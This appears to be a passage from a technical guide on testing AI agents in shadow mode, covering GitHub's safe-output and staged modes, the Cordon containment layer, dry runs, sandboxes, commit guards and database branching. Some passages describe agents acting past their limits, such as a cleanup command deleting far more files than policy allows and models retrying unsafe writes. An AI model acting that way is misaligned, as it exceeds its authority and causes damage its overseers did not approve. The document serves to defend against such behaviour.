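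Suppose the agent finds a memory leak and wants to file an issue. Its token is read-only, so it cannot do this directly. Instead, it calls a tool named "create_issue" with a title, a description and labels. The gateway that receives the call has no access to GitHub's API. It checks the call against the schema and adds one line to a file. The agent gets the reply "success" and continues its work.

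After the agent exits, the system stores the file and passes it to a second job, which has permission to write issues. GitHub requires the two jobs to communicate only through this file because it leaves an audit trail and makes tampering detectable. The second job rechecks each request's structure and counts the requests of each type. It then removes dangerous content from the text, checks that the target repository is allowed, and resolves references between requests. Only requests that pass all these checks reach GitHub's API.

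The count check is all-or-nothing. If a workflow may create three issues and the agent asks for five, the job rejects all five, since creating only some could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. At later stages, one failed request doesn't stop the others, and the job doesn't undo requests that have already succeeded.

"Success" in the gateway's reply therefore means only that the request is in the file. According to GitHub's reference guide, each recorded request now returns an identifier that "acknowledges recording, not execution success". The agent can attach that identifier to a later request, which then runs only if the earlier one has succeeded. For example, a comment announcing the new issue can depend on the issue's creation.

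To try out an agent, a team turns on staged mode. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent completes its work as usual, but the second job writes a preview instead of carrying out the requests. The preview gives the title, text, labels and assignees of each issue the job would have created, with a note that it created none. GitHub suggests starting the workflow from a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the prompt and repeating until the output looks right.

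Staged mode avoids most of the trouble with stub replies. It takes effect in the second job, so the agent gets largely the same replies as in live use, where it doesn't see the results of its writes either. An online shop could build its support agent the same way, with refunds that run after the agent has finished. The trial would be more faithful, but the live agent couldn't respond when the payment provider refuses a refund.

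Staged mode can still let real writes through if it isn't set up carefully. A team can turn it on for one type of request and leave the others live, so a workflow that previews its code changes may still post real comments. (A live comment that depends on a staged issue doesn't run, because a staged request does not count as a success.) Jobs that the team has written itself need even more care, because GitHub passes them a setting that shows staged mode is on, but their own code has to check it. If the author of a Slack notification job forgets the check, the trial sends a real message to colleagues.

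The file of requests also remains usable after the run. GitHub lets a repository's administrators and maintainers replay safe outputs by hand, which is useful after a technical failure in live use. But a job that can pay refunds should never have access to a file of shadow refunds, because staff will already have dealt with those orders.

### Referring to things that do not exist yet

Delayed writes cause the same problem as the missing refund number. An agent that files an issue can't cite its number in a later comment, because GitHub hasn't assigned one yet.

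GitHub solves this with temporary identifiers. When the agent requests the issue, it chooses an identifier, such as "aw_leak1", and writes "#aw_leak1" in the comment. The second job creates the issue and replaces the identifier in the comment with the issue's number, such as 214, before posting it. If the agent uses one identifier for two issues, the job rejects the request as ambiguous. The link to Jira, a separate task tracker, works similarly, except that the tool gives the agent the temporary identifier.

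A placeholder for the refund number could work the same way in the shop's shadow run, although nothing would replace it. The email would read "your refund number is" followed by the placeholder, so a reviewer could see that the agent had put the right value in the right place.

A placeholder can carry a value from one step to another, but the agent can't use it to make a decision that depends on the value. SSW, a software consultancy, warns developers about this limit, using the example of a workflow that files issues about outdated documentation and then proposes changes that link to each issue by number. The workflow fails as written because the issues don't exist until the agent has finished. Temporary identifiers should be enough for the links, but they don't help if the agent has to read the created issue, or find out whether GitHub accepted it, before continuing.

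In the refund case, the shop could send the email only if the refund is accepted. This would avoid making the customer a false promise, but a customer whose refund is refused would get no message, because the agent has finished by the time the refusal arrives and cannot write a different email.

SSW's solution is to split the work into two workflows, with the second starting after the first has created its issues. This works live because the second agent can read the real results, but in staged mode the first workflow creates no issues, so the second has nothing to work on. To try out the second agent, a team has to give it prepared issues or let the first agent write to a test repository.

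### The steps before live use

GitHub recommends moving a workflow to live use in four steps. The workflow first only reports what it finds, then runs in staged mode. If necessary, it next runs in shadow evaluation, where it makes real writes to a disposable target. Finally, it writes to production.

Staged mode shows what the agent would do, so it suits a team that mainly worries about the agent's judgement, such as whether a late parcel warrants a 40-euro refund. Shadow evaluation tests whether the writes themselves work. A preview cannot show that a token lacks a necessary permission, that two simultaneous runs create duplicate issues, or that an update leaves a record in the wrong state. The shop could run a similar test by issuing refunds in a test account at its payment provider, where no real money moves.

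GitHub suggests using three repositories. The production repository receives the real events and the staff's decisions, the second stores the agent's predictions and later corrections, and the third is a temporary target for test writes. GitHub advises keeping the third small and disposable so that nobody starts treating it as the true record.

It also advises recording who made each later correction, and whether that was a person or a program. If an automated rule changes a ticket after the agent's prediction, the change is weak evidence of whether the agent was right. For the late parcel, the team would want to compare the agent's 40 euros with a refund that a staff member chose, not one that a script issued to every customer on a delayed delivery route.

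### Cordon holds back the whole task

GitHub mostly checks one request at a time. Cordon, which Chen and colleagues presented in June 2026, holds all of a task's effects until it can check them together. It treats the task as a transaction, which in databases means a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

Their main example is an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is normal by itself, but the combination is dangerous because the key may travel from the logs through the summary into the message.

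Cordon lets reads run immediately and keeps track of their results. When the agent changes a file, Cordon applies the change to a private working copy, so the agent sees its edit if it reopens the file, but the real file stays unchanged. Messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox with their destination and content. Cordon also records which results the agent used for which later actions, so it can connect the Slack message to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form.

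At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole. It looks for a path from secret data to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it, and for untrusted text that led to a change in a sensitive file. It also checks that the agent stayed within its authority. Any human approval covers one action at one destination for a limited time. If the task passes, Cordon copies its file changes to the real workspace and releases its outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

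For a shadow run, a team would set Cordon to discard every task and keep the record. The private copy is especially useful here because it keeps later file reads from conflicting with stub replies. It doesn't help with the support agent's ticket, because Chen and colleagues count an update to an outside ticket system as an external effect, so the update would wait in the outbox. If the agent looked at the ticket again, the ticket would still appear open unless the layer adjusted the reply.

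Cordon stopped every harmful effect in the 45 tasks, each pairing one of nine kinds of existing defence with one of five kinds of risk. In one task, the agent runs a command to clean up a folder. An ordinary sandbox would allow the command because it stays inside the folder the agent may use, but it deletes far more files than the policy allows. Cordon runs the command on the private copy first, checks the list of deletions and discards them.

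Holding effects back took a moderate amount of time in these tests. A task took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when the testers approved every flagged action (including the wait for approval), and 23.6 seconds when they rejected every flagged action. Across the different approval settings, the agents used 24% to 28% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for model use. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to risky tasks that Cordon cut short. A shadow run should let the agent finish, so a team shouldn't expect the same saving. Cordon's own processing time is more relevant to a shadow run, and it took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval.

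Cordon did not make agents worse at harmless tasks. On part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. On part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 100% both with and without Cordon. These results suggest that an agent can work normally while a layer holds back the effects of its actions. They are weaker evidence about tasks in which the agent needs an outside service's answer to choose its next step.

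The team also ran 15 trials with scripted failures to measure how well Cordon cleans up after a failed task. This matters in a shadow run because leftover files from one case can influence the next. Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the follow-up task worked in all 15 trials. The usual restore command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, took 11 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and no follow-up task worked. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials. It failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git does not fully restore.

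Cordon can hold back only the effects it can observe. Chen and colleagues list unsupported plugins, services that change while the agent is using them, and tools with hidden side effects as cases it may miss. When Cordon cannot analyse a tool, it either blocks the tool or lets it run and records that the tool crossed the boundary. A shadow run has to block the tool, because logging a side effect does not prevent it. Reads also bypass the outbox, so the outbox does not hold back any side effects they have.

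The refund stays in the outbox with the correct order number and amount, but Cordon cannot determine whether the payment provider would have accepted it.

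## What do dry-run modes check, and what do they leave out?

Only the payment provider can tell whether it would have accepted the 40-euro refund. Some systems offer a dry run, which checks a request without carrying it out. An interception layer can forward the agent's request as a dry run, then return a stub reply if the check passes or the system's own error if it fails, instead of reporting success every time. The usefulness of the result depends on how much of the normal processing the dry run includes.

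### From permission alone to everything except saving

| Dry run | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, local mode | Nothing on the server; it prints the request it would send | Everything only the server can check |
| Amazon EC2, which rents out servers | Permission | Whether this particular request would work |
| AWS Key Management Service, which holds encryption keys | Permission and parameters | The operation itself |
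| Amazon Kinesis, which carries streams of records between programs | Permission, parameters and whether the stream exists | Permission to use the stream's encryption key |
| Kubernetes, server mode | Permission, validity, default values, conflicts and the company's own rules | Saving the result, and whatever happens afterwards |

AWS documents only two replies for the EC2 dry run, one for callers with permission and one for callers without it. A similar check for refunds would show whether the agent's account has permission to issue them, but would show nothing about the late parcel.

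The Key Management Service also checks the request's parameters, but its dry runs have side effects. According to *Testing your permissions*, AWS bills them as ordinary requests, logs them and counts them against the same quota. Many dry runs can therefore use up quota that production requests need, as a shadow agent's reads can.

AWS added a dry run to Kinesis in September 2026. Before that, developers often tested their permissions by sending a record that was too large, expecting Kinesis to check the permission and then reject the record. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) warns that if the size limit ever changed, the record would enter the production stream and reach every program that reads it. A shop that tests its refund system by requesting an impossibly large refund takes the same kind of risk.

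Kinesis allows one dry run per second per stream, according to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*. This limit is separate from the limit on real writes, so dry runs don't use up capacity for those writes, but an agent can easily exceed it. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tested the feature two days after its release and reported in *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026) that 176 dry runs left no records in the stream. When the tester sent 60 small requests in quick succession, all the real writes succeeded, but Kinesis rejected 28 of the 60 dry runs. The error had the same name as the one for an overloaded stream, so an interception layer that passed it on would show the agent a failure it wouldn't have met live.

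The same test shows the benefit of running checks on the real system. The reference documentation gave a maximum record size of 10 MiB, but this stream accepted only 1 MiB, and the dry run applied the lower limit. A schema check based on the documentation would have accepted the larger record.

All three AWS services return an error even when the check passes. In Classmethod's test, the command-line tool gave the same exit code whether the check passed or a permission was missing, and only the error name differed. An agent that received this error directly might conclude that its action had failed and try again. The layer has to recognise the error that means "this would have worked" and replace it with a normal success reply.

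### A dry run needs permission to write

A dry run doesn't fit well with read-only access. Kubernetes' *API Overview* states that a dry run requires the same permission as the real change, and the AWS checks pass only if the caller has that permission. A credential that can get a useful dry-run answer about the refund could therefore also issue the refund if a single parameter were changed.

In Kubernetes, a request marked "dryRun=All" changes nothing, but one marked just "dryRun", with no value, makes a real change. Because this mistake is easy to make, the agent should never set the parameter itself. The gateway that holds the credentials can add it to every write and block writes to any system without a dry-run mode.

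### How Kubernetes handles extensions

Kubernetes runs programs across groups of machines. Its server receives each request to change something, checks permission, fills in default values, validates the result and saves it. The local dry run skips all of this because it never contacts the server. The server's dry run does everything except the save and returns the object it would have stored. A payment system with a server dry run like this would check the refund against every rule and return the complete refund record without paying anyone.

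A request can have side effects even when the server doesn't save the result, because companies can add extensions, called admission webhooks, that the server calls while it processes the request. One extension might reject a request that breaks company policy. Another, in an example from Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, ensures that every web server runs in at least three copies. An extension is a separate program, so it may also write to another system, and the Kubernetes server can't stop it.

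Some of Kubernetes' built-in controls had a similar problem. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry-run feature, gives the example of the quota control, which adjusts the remaining allowance while the request is still in progress. A dry run would have used up allowance for an object that was never created. The developers had to check every built-in control and change those with side effects.

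They couldn't do the same for extensions written by other people, so each extension has to declare that it is safe. Its author marks it "None" if it never has side effects, or "NoneOnDryRun" if it suppresses them during dry runs. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, if an extension has neither mark, the server doesn't call it and the whole dry run fails.

Refusing is the right default because both alternatives are worse. If the server called the extension anyway, the dry run might change something outside Kubernetes, and the reply wouldn't show it. If the server skipped the extension, the dry run might approve a request that the extension would have rejected. After a refusal, the team still doesn't know whether the request would be accepted, but the refusal is visible and does no damage.

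Kubernetes requires extensions with side effects to correct their records periodically, because a later step may reject a request after an extension has recorded it. An unsafe dry run would still be unacceptable, because the quota it used up could block a colleague's real request until the correction.

The strict default sometimes breaks things. Koski reported in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that the deployment tool Juju had installed an extension without the declaration. Istio, a networking program that checks existing infrastructure as it starts, then couldn't finish its setup. Juju's developers released a fix.

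Kubernetes relies on an admission webhook's author to declare accurately that the webhook has no side effects during a dry run, just as the read-only label on an MCP tool relies on the tool's author. If the webhook's declaration is missing, though, Kubernetes rejects any dry-run request that would call it.

Even this thorough dry run shows only that the server would accept the request. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide to an add-on for running web services, notes that the check starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. For instance, it doesn't look up the software image the service is supposed to run, so a wrong image name could pass. Similarly, a payment provider might accept a refund that the customer's bank later returns.

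The values a dry run generates are also unreliable. In Kubernetes, the names, identifiers and network addresses will probably differ from those in the real run. A generated refund number would have the same problem, so the layer would still need its placeholder.

### Test accounts for payments and customer records

Business services often offer a test account, where a request runs in full on invented or copied records. Stripe, a payment company, calls these accounts sandboxes. Its *Testing use cases* explains that they return simulated customers, payments and refunds, and that no money moves through banks or card networks. Developers can also trigger declined cards and disputes. The shop can use a sandbox to check that its refund tool sends valid requests and handles a refusal.

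A sandbox can't check the refund for the late parcel, because Stripe keeps test and live objects separate and the customer's payment is live. The shop would have to create a test payment for the same amount and refund it instead. The test refund would succeed even if a colleague had already refunded the real payment, unless the shop had also copied that earlier refund into the sandbox.

Test accounts also follow somewhat different rules from live ones. In a Stripe sandbox, the identity service performs no checks and the dispute process is simpler. A new sandbox can start with the live account's settings, but Stripe's *Sandbox settings* warns that the settings can diverge at any time. Amazon's *Differences between environments*, a guide to Amazon Pay, says the sandbox cancels an authorised but uncollected payment after two days instead of 30 and can't show what a buyer sees when a payment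 is declined.

A test account may not be fully separate from production either. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with the live account, so changing one of them in test mode can change how the business takes real payments. Stripe's newer sandboxes keep their settings separate, and Stripe recommends them for new work.

Salesforce, which sells software for customer records, offers sandboxes that match the live data more closely. It describes them as a way to test changes against copies of production data and users. But a copy made last month doesn't contain this morning's complaint, so a team using one for a shadow run has to refresh it often or add each new case.

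Copied customer records contain real email addresses, so the test account needs a way to keep messages from reaching them. Stripe's sandboxes don't email customers by default, although staff can still send an invoice or receipt by hand. Salesforce restricts email through a setting with several levels, and Apex Hours' *Understanding Email Deliverability Settings in Salesforce* gives "System Email Only" as the default for new sandboxes. The strictest level blocks everything except password resets. An administrator who allows sending to test an email agent removes this protection.

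Other vendors alter the addresses. Oracle's *Why do all email addresses have .invalid appended to them* explains that Oracle adds ".invalid" to every staff and customer address when it creates a test site for its customer-service software. It does this only once, so addresses added later are live. An answer in *Sandbox Question* (2023), a thread on Zendesk's support forum, describes a similar switch to example.com addresses, which an administrator can reverse. Salesforce's automatic scrambling is narrower. Sage People's *Actions after sandbox creation and refresh* describes it for the people who log in to the system, so a team can't rely on it to protect customers.

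The sandbox for Paddle, another payment service, instead delivers email to addresses at the account's own domain and forwards the rest to the account's main address. This keeps test emails from reaching customers but can fill a colleague's inbox.

Changing an address also changes what the agent reads. A support agent that sees ".invalid" at the end of a customer's address may reasonably report a typing error instead of sending the email. The team can avoid this by leaving the address alone and directing all outgoing mail to a program that collects it. PreviewProof (2025) recommends Mailpit, which displays each message as the recipient would see it. PreviewProof considers the email service SendGrid's sandbox mode useful only for checking that the call succeeds. For the late parcel, the team mainly wants to read what the agent wrote, so a mail collector is the better choice.

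### Steps that depend on each other

A dry run creates nothing for later steps to use. In the Kubernetes design, a dry-run update to an object that doesn't exist returns "not found", as a real update would. If an agent creates an object and then updates it, both as dry runs, the update returns an error even though both steps would have worked live.

The shop's third step can fail in the same way. If the ticket system looks up the refund number before closing a ticket, it will reject the update because the dry run created no refund. The agent then has to handle an error that occurs only in the trial.

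A dry run can also approve steps that would fail together. If the customer paid 60 euros and the agent requests two refunds of 40 euros, both pass because the first doesn't reduce the amount left to refund. A live provider would refuse the second. The interception layer could keep its own running total, but it would have to reproduce more and more of the provider's rules. A writable copy of the data avoids both errors because it already contains the first change when the second request arrives.

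### When a passed check is out of date

A passed dry run reflects the order's state at the time of the check. In a shadow run, that is usually close to when the live agent would have issued the refund. The result is no longer reliable if the team saves the agent's refunds for approval and issues them the next day, because a colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime.

The staff's work can also distort the result. If a staff member refunds the late parcel at 10:00 and the agent tries the same refund in a dry run at 10:05, the provider refuses it because the order has already been refunded. A live agent working alone wouldn't have met this refusal. The team needs to record when staff acted and disregard refusals that their work caused.

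Zheng and colleagues measured how much damage can result when something changes between the check and the action. They built 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. After the agent's program read the state of a record, a second program made a change that either was harmless or made the planned action unsafe. The researchers replayed the same proposed actions under different commit guards, which are rules that decide whether a write may go ahead. A separate checker then examined what had changed in the database.

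The table gives results for 3,520 scripted decisions per guard, with the second program's change forced into the gap before the write. The last column also counts cases where the second program had already produced the right result.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
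| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check it, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

A dry run followed by a real request works like the second row, which did no better than having no check in this test, where the change always came at the worst moment. When changes arrived at random times, checking first led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while unguarded writes were unsafe 66.0% of the time under one heavy load. The separate check did well because it ran after the agent had finished thinking, typically less than a millisecond before the write. A dry run gives similar protection if it runs immediately before the real refund, but not if it ran the day before.

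The most reliable guards make the check part of the write. The shop would send a single request to refund 40 euros only if nobody has refunded the order yet. Kubernetes offers a simpler guard. An update includes the version of the object the sender last read, and it fails with a conflict error if the object has changed since. The same guard on the shop's orders would block the refund even if a colleague had only added a note.

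The version number should come from the interception layer rather than the model. Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. When the guard used the version number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when the software around the model recorded the version itself. Phi-4-mini, one of the three models, miswrote the version number it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

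A guard also has to include the right conditions. When the researchers added five dangers that their safety conditions did not cover, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, a guard that checked only those conditions allowed all five unsafe actions in every trial. Checks that span two systems were also weak. When a separate service confirmed the agent's authority before the write, 9.1% of writes were unsafe because someone had withdrawn that authority between the check and the write. A shop that keeps refund approvals in one system and payments in another has the same gap.

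Explaining why a guard had blocked an action reduced retries, as it did in the tests by Sankar and colleagues. When no retry was safe, the models still retried 48.2% of the time if they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. An interception layer should therefore pass on the details of a failed dry run, such as "this order was refunded at 10:00".

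The researchers chose the mix of harmless and dangerous changes, so the percentages are useful for comparing guards but not for predicting how often a shop's refunds would go wrong. The shop can estimate that from its own records by counting how often an order changes after the agent reads it and before the agent requests a refund.

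## How can the agent write to a copy instead?

A team can let the agent's writes take effect in a copy that nobody else uses, instead of holding them back or only checking them. When the agent rereads the order there, it finds the refund it issued, and later steps can build on it. The team throws the copy away once the agent has finished handling the complaint.

Full copies of a large database are slow to make and expensive to keep. Many current systems therefore offer branches, which are isolated, writable copies that share unchanged data with the original.

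### Copy-on-write

Suppose the shop's database takes up 500 GB. Databases store data in fixed-size blocks called pages. In PostgreSQL a page is normally 8 KB, so this database has about 60 million of them. To create a branch, the system sets up a second set of pointers to these pages instead of copying them, so the size of the database hardly affects how long this takes.

When the agent refunds the late parcel, the system copies the page that holds the order, changes the copy, and points the branch to it. This is called copy-on-write. If the agent reads the order again, it sees the refund. Production still points to the old page, so a colleague who opens the same order there doesn't see the refund. If the agent's work changes 2 MB of pages, the branch adds 256 pages to the 60 million. A full copy would need another 500 GB, and AWS notes that copying a 2 TB database could take hours.

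Changes to either production or its clone can reduce how much storage they share. AWS's *Cloning a volume for an Amazon Aurora DB cluster* gives an example for Aurora, its cloud database, in which production and the clone start with the same four pages. Production then changes page 1 and the clone changes page 4, so they share only pages 2 and 3. The system has to keep the old page 1 for as long as the clone exists. A branch kept for a week therefore takes up storage for everything staff have changed that week, which may be far more than the agent's 2 MB.

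### Other ways to keep the writes apart

| Method | Where the agent finds its refund | Main drawback in a shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | In the copy | Takes hours to make and doubles the storage |
| Transaction that always rolls back | Inside the open transaction | Runs on the live database and can hold up staff |
| Overlay on live data | In the live order, to which the overlay adds the refund | Has to imitate the database's rules |
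| Branch | In the branch's own pages | Receives none of the changes staff make later |

A transaction looks like the easiest option, because most business databases already support it. The agent program opens a transaction, records a refund on the order, lets the agent read the result and rolls everything back. The refund is visible only inside that transaction. But the agent needs permission to write to the live database, and a mistaken commit would make the change permanent. The open transaction also locks the order, so a colleague who tries to refund it has to wait for the agent to finish, perhaps for minutes.

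*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases are designed for short transactions. While a transaction stays open, the database has to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clear away. A rollback can also leave traces. PostgreSQL doesn't reuse serial numbers taken by a rolled-back transaction, so the shop's refund numbers might have unexplained gaps. Rolling back works better on a copy, where the team can use it to clean up after one complaint before starting the next.

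An overlay reads live data over a read-only connection and adds the agent's own writes to the results, as an interception layer can do with a recorded refund. This is easy for one order but much harder for a query such as "total refunds this week", because the overlay must work out how the agent's changes affect the answer. ServiceWeaver, a research system that Ang and colleagues describe, stores the added and deleted rows for each table and rewrites queries to account for them. Production never checks the agent's writes, so a simple overlay may accept a refund that the real database would refuse.

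Overlays suit files better, because programs refer to files by name. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system for agents. The first time an agent changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's own folder. For later reads, BranchFS checks that folder first, then any parent branches, and finally the original folder. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the original doesn't reappear.

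Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. Discarding 1 MB of changes took 0.9 milliseconds. Reading was slower, at 1,655 MB per second instead of the usual 8,800, although a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unchanged files reached 7,236. None of this would noticeably slow down an agent that waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for each reply from its model.

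BranchFS is risky to use directly on a folder that staff share. It makes the original read-only while branches exist, which would stop staff from saving their work, so the team would have to branch from a snapshot instead. Also, if the folder contains a link to an absolute path elsewhere on the machine, the agent could follow the link and change the real file.

### Exploring alternatives and running in shadow

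Most of these systems are for agents that explore alternatives. A coding agent may try three fixes in three branches, keep the one that passes the tests and discard the others. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, which offers PostgreSQL with branches, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people.

A shadow run needs only one branch for each complaint and always discards it, so it doesn't need to compare branches or merge the best one into production. This changes how a team should interpret the test results.

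Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, with a limit of two hours for each. No system completed all five. The hardest case that a shadow run might resemble was a 1,000-step search through possible plans. Neon completed 33 steps, and Dolt, a database modelled on Git, completed 170. Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once, and Dolt's reads became too slow.

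Neon gives each branch its own computing instance, which keeps reads fast but slows branching. Creating a branch took 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Dolt stores data in a tree, and a new branch is little more than a pointer to the root. This design makes branching nearly instant but slows reads, which were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

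Another of the five workloads is much closer to a shadow run. To find the cause of a failure, a single worker creates ten branches one at a time, makes 50 changes in each, runs a check and deletes the branch before creating the next. Five of the six systems completed it. The sixth, Xata, did not because the company disabled the researchers' access. Neon's limit of 20 branches would be enough for many shops. If 300 complaints arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and the agent spends two minutes on each, an average of 1.25 branches exist at any one time.

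The speeds are a less reliable guide, because nobody else used the databases during the tests, while in a shadow run staff change the parent database all day. A team should also check what deleting a branch removes. Dolt kept the history of deleted branches, so a discarded branch may leave customers' personal data on the disk.

### One complaint, several systems

The late parcel involves an order database, a ticket system, a payment provider and a mail server. The agent may also have files and a running program with its own memory. If the team branches the orders at 10:00 but copies the tickets at 10:05, and a colleague issues a refund in between, the copied ticket mentions a refund that the branched order doesn't show. The agent then has to resolve a contradiction that never existed in production.

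*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that copying everything at the same moment is difficult because databases, file systems and running programs have no transaction in common. In one example, an agent loads the structure of a database into a Python session and then tries out changes to the database. If the environment branches only the database, the Python session can hold an outdated description of it. If the environment branches only the session, the agent's changes reach the shared database.

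One solution is to copy all or much of the machine's state. The same paper describes Chkpt, a tool that saves the state of an agent's environment. In early tests, it saved the file system in 66 milliseconds, regardless of size, while containers took 11.21 seconds to save 2 GB. Chkpt saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds. Podman, a program that runs containers, took 8.84 seconds to do the same with CRIU, a tool that saves running processes.

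*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a running container with its processes, memory, files and internal network. Memory is copy-on-write too, in 4 KB pages. The researchers tested this on chip-design software, which is slow to start. Cloning a prepared session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save it to disk and load it again. After each had done some work, six clones used 12.2 GB of memory in total, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate sessions. The tests replayed fixed commands without a language model, so they measure the time and memory that cloning takes, not how well an agent works in a clone.

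The shop could use this by running copies of its order database, its ticket system and the agent in one container, then cloning the container for each complaint so that all the parts match. The team would still have to load current data from production first, and many shops rent their ticket system from a company that won't let them run a copy. Some hosting companies offer part of this as a service. Neon, for example, now branches file storage, sign-in and server functions along with the database, which helps with whatever the shop runs on Neon.

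None of these methods works for the payment provider. It keeps the shop's records on its own servers, along with those of thousands of other businesses, and the shop can't create a separate version in which the refund took place. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help either. *Atomix* (2026), which proposes transactions for agents' tool calls, notes that this restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo an update to a remote system. According to Ang and colleagues, either the outside service has to offer versions of its own state, or the environment has to imitate the service with recorded replies or a model.

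A branch therefore also needs an interception layer. For the late parcel, the layer sends a stub reply to the shop's own refund code, which then writes the placeholder refund number to the order in the branch. When the agent updates the ticket, the copied ticket system finds the refund and allows the ticket to close, which it would not do after a dry run. The layer holds the email, much as Chen and colleagues hold outgoing messages in Cordon's outbox.

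### Drift

Staff keep working on the live records while the agent works on its copy, so the two begin to differ, which is called drift. The copy lacks the changes staff and customers have made since the team created it, and it contains changes that only the agent has made.

A copy that doesn't receive live updates for a few minutes can be an advantage. If the team creates the branch when the complaint arrives, the agent sees the case as the staff first saw it. A colleague's refund three minutes later doesn't appear in the branch, so it can't reveal the answer or cause the provider-style refusal that spoiled the dry run. But the agent also misses later information that it would have received live. If the customer writes again at 10:02 to say the parcel is damaged as well as late, the agent may offer 40 euros for a problem that now calls for a replacement.

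The agent's own writes cause more trouble the longer the copy is kept, because customers respond to what staff did in production, while the copy contains what the agent did instead. Suppose the agent refunds 40 euros in its copy, while a staff member refunds 25 euros in production. A week later, the customer complains that 25 euros was too little. The complaint makes no sense to the agent, because its copy shows a refund of 40 euros.

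The team can limit drift by refreshing the copy. Neon's reset replaces everything in a branch with the parent's latest data. Databricks has a similar reset that keeps the connection details, so the agent can use the refreshed branch without new settings. Both resets discard whatever the agent has written, which affects how often a team can use them.

| Refresh | What the agent works with | What can go wrong | Where it fits |
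|---|---|---|---|
| Before each task | The case as it stood at the start, plus the agent's own writes | The agent misses anything that happens during the task | Short tasks such as the late parcel |
| Before each step | The latest live data | The reset erases the refund before the agent updates the ticket | Long tasks that depend on changing data, such as stock levels |
| Never | An increasingly outdated copy | New cases are missing, and the agent's earlier decisions affect later ones | Comparing two versions of an agent on the same old cases |

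To refresh before each step without losing the refund, the system has to reapply the agent's writes to the new data. This can fail if a colleague has refunded the order in the meantime, because the order may not have 40 euros left to refund. An overlay has the same problem because it always reads the latest data. For the late parcel, a new branch for each complaint is the best choice.

The choice depends on how fast the team can make a copy. Microsoft says that copying an environment in Power Platform, its system for business applications, can take up to 8 hours, or 24 if it holds a lot of data. A shop with a tool like this could refresh its copy overnight at best, and would have to add each day's complaints by hand.

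Some databases can also branch from a past state if they have kept enough history. The shop could then run the agent at night and still give it each order as it stood when the complaint came in. But live reads could give the agent later information. At midnight, the courier's tracking page may show that the parcel has gone back to the warehouse, which nobody knew at ten in the morning. The team would have to save such pages during the day.

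Whatever the schedule, the team can measure drift with a script that runs at the end of each task. The script compares the records the agent read with the same records in production and lists the ones that changed while the agent was working. If a customer's second message is on the list, the team should set that case aside or judge the agent only on what it could see.

### What a copied system may do by itself

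Copied data does nothing until a program acts on it, but a copy of a whole business application includes the jobs that charge customers, send reminders and order deliveries, often with working passwords. Those jobs can cause side effects even if the agent never makes a call.

AccessAlly's *How to Prevent Duplicate Payment Charges while using a Staging Site*, a guide for a system that sells memberships, warns that the software cannot detect whether it is running on the live site or on a copy. If the live site collects subscription payments, the copy collects them too, and customers pay twice. An older guide to Odoo, a widely used business application, also warns that a duplicated database sends emails, processes payments and places delivery orders like the original.

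| What the copy contains | What it may do | How to disarm it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Charge subscriptions or send a mass mailing | Switch off the scheduler before the copy starts |
| Queued emails and pending jobs | Send messages that production is also about to send | Delete the queue |
| Webhooks, which send a message to another system when something happens | Notify a courier or warehouse about the agent's changes | Replace the address with one that leads nowhere |
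| Rules that run when a record changes | Call an outside service when the agent updates the ticket | Read each rule, then disable or redirect it |
| Mailbox connections | Collect or send real customers' mail | Disconnect the mailbox |
| Passwords and keys for payment, bank and delivery services | Let any job that is still active do real work | Overwrite them with dummy values |
| Subscriptions to another database's changes | Duplicate production's subscription | Remove them before the copy starts |

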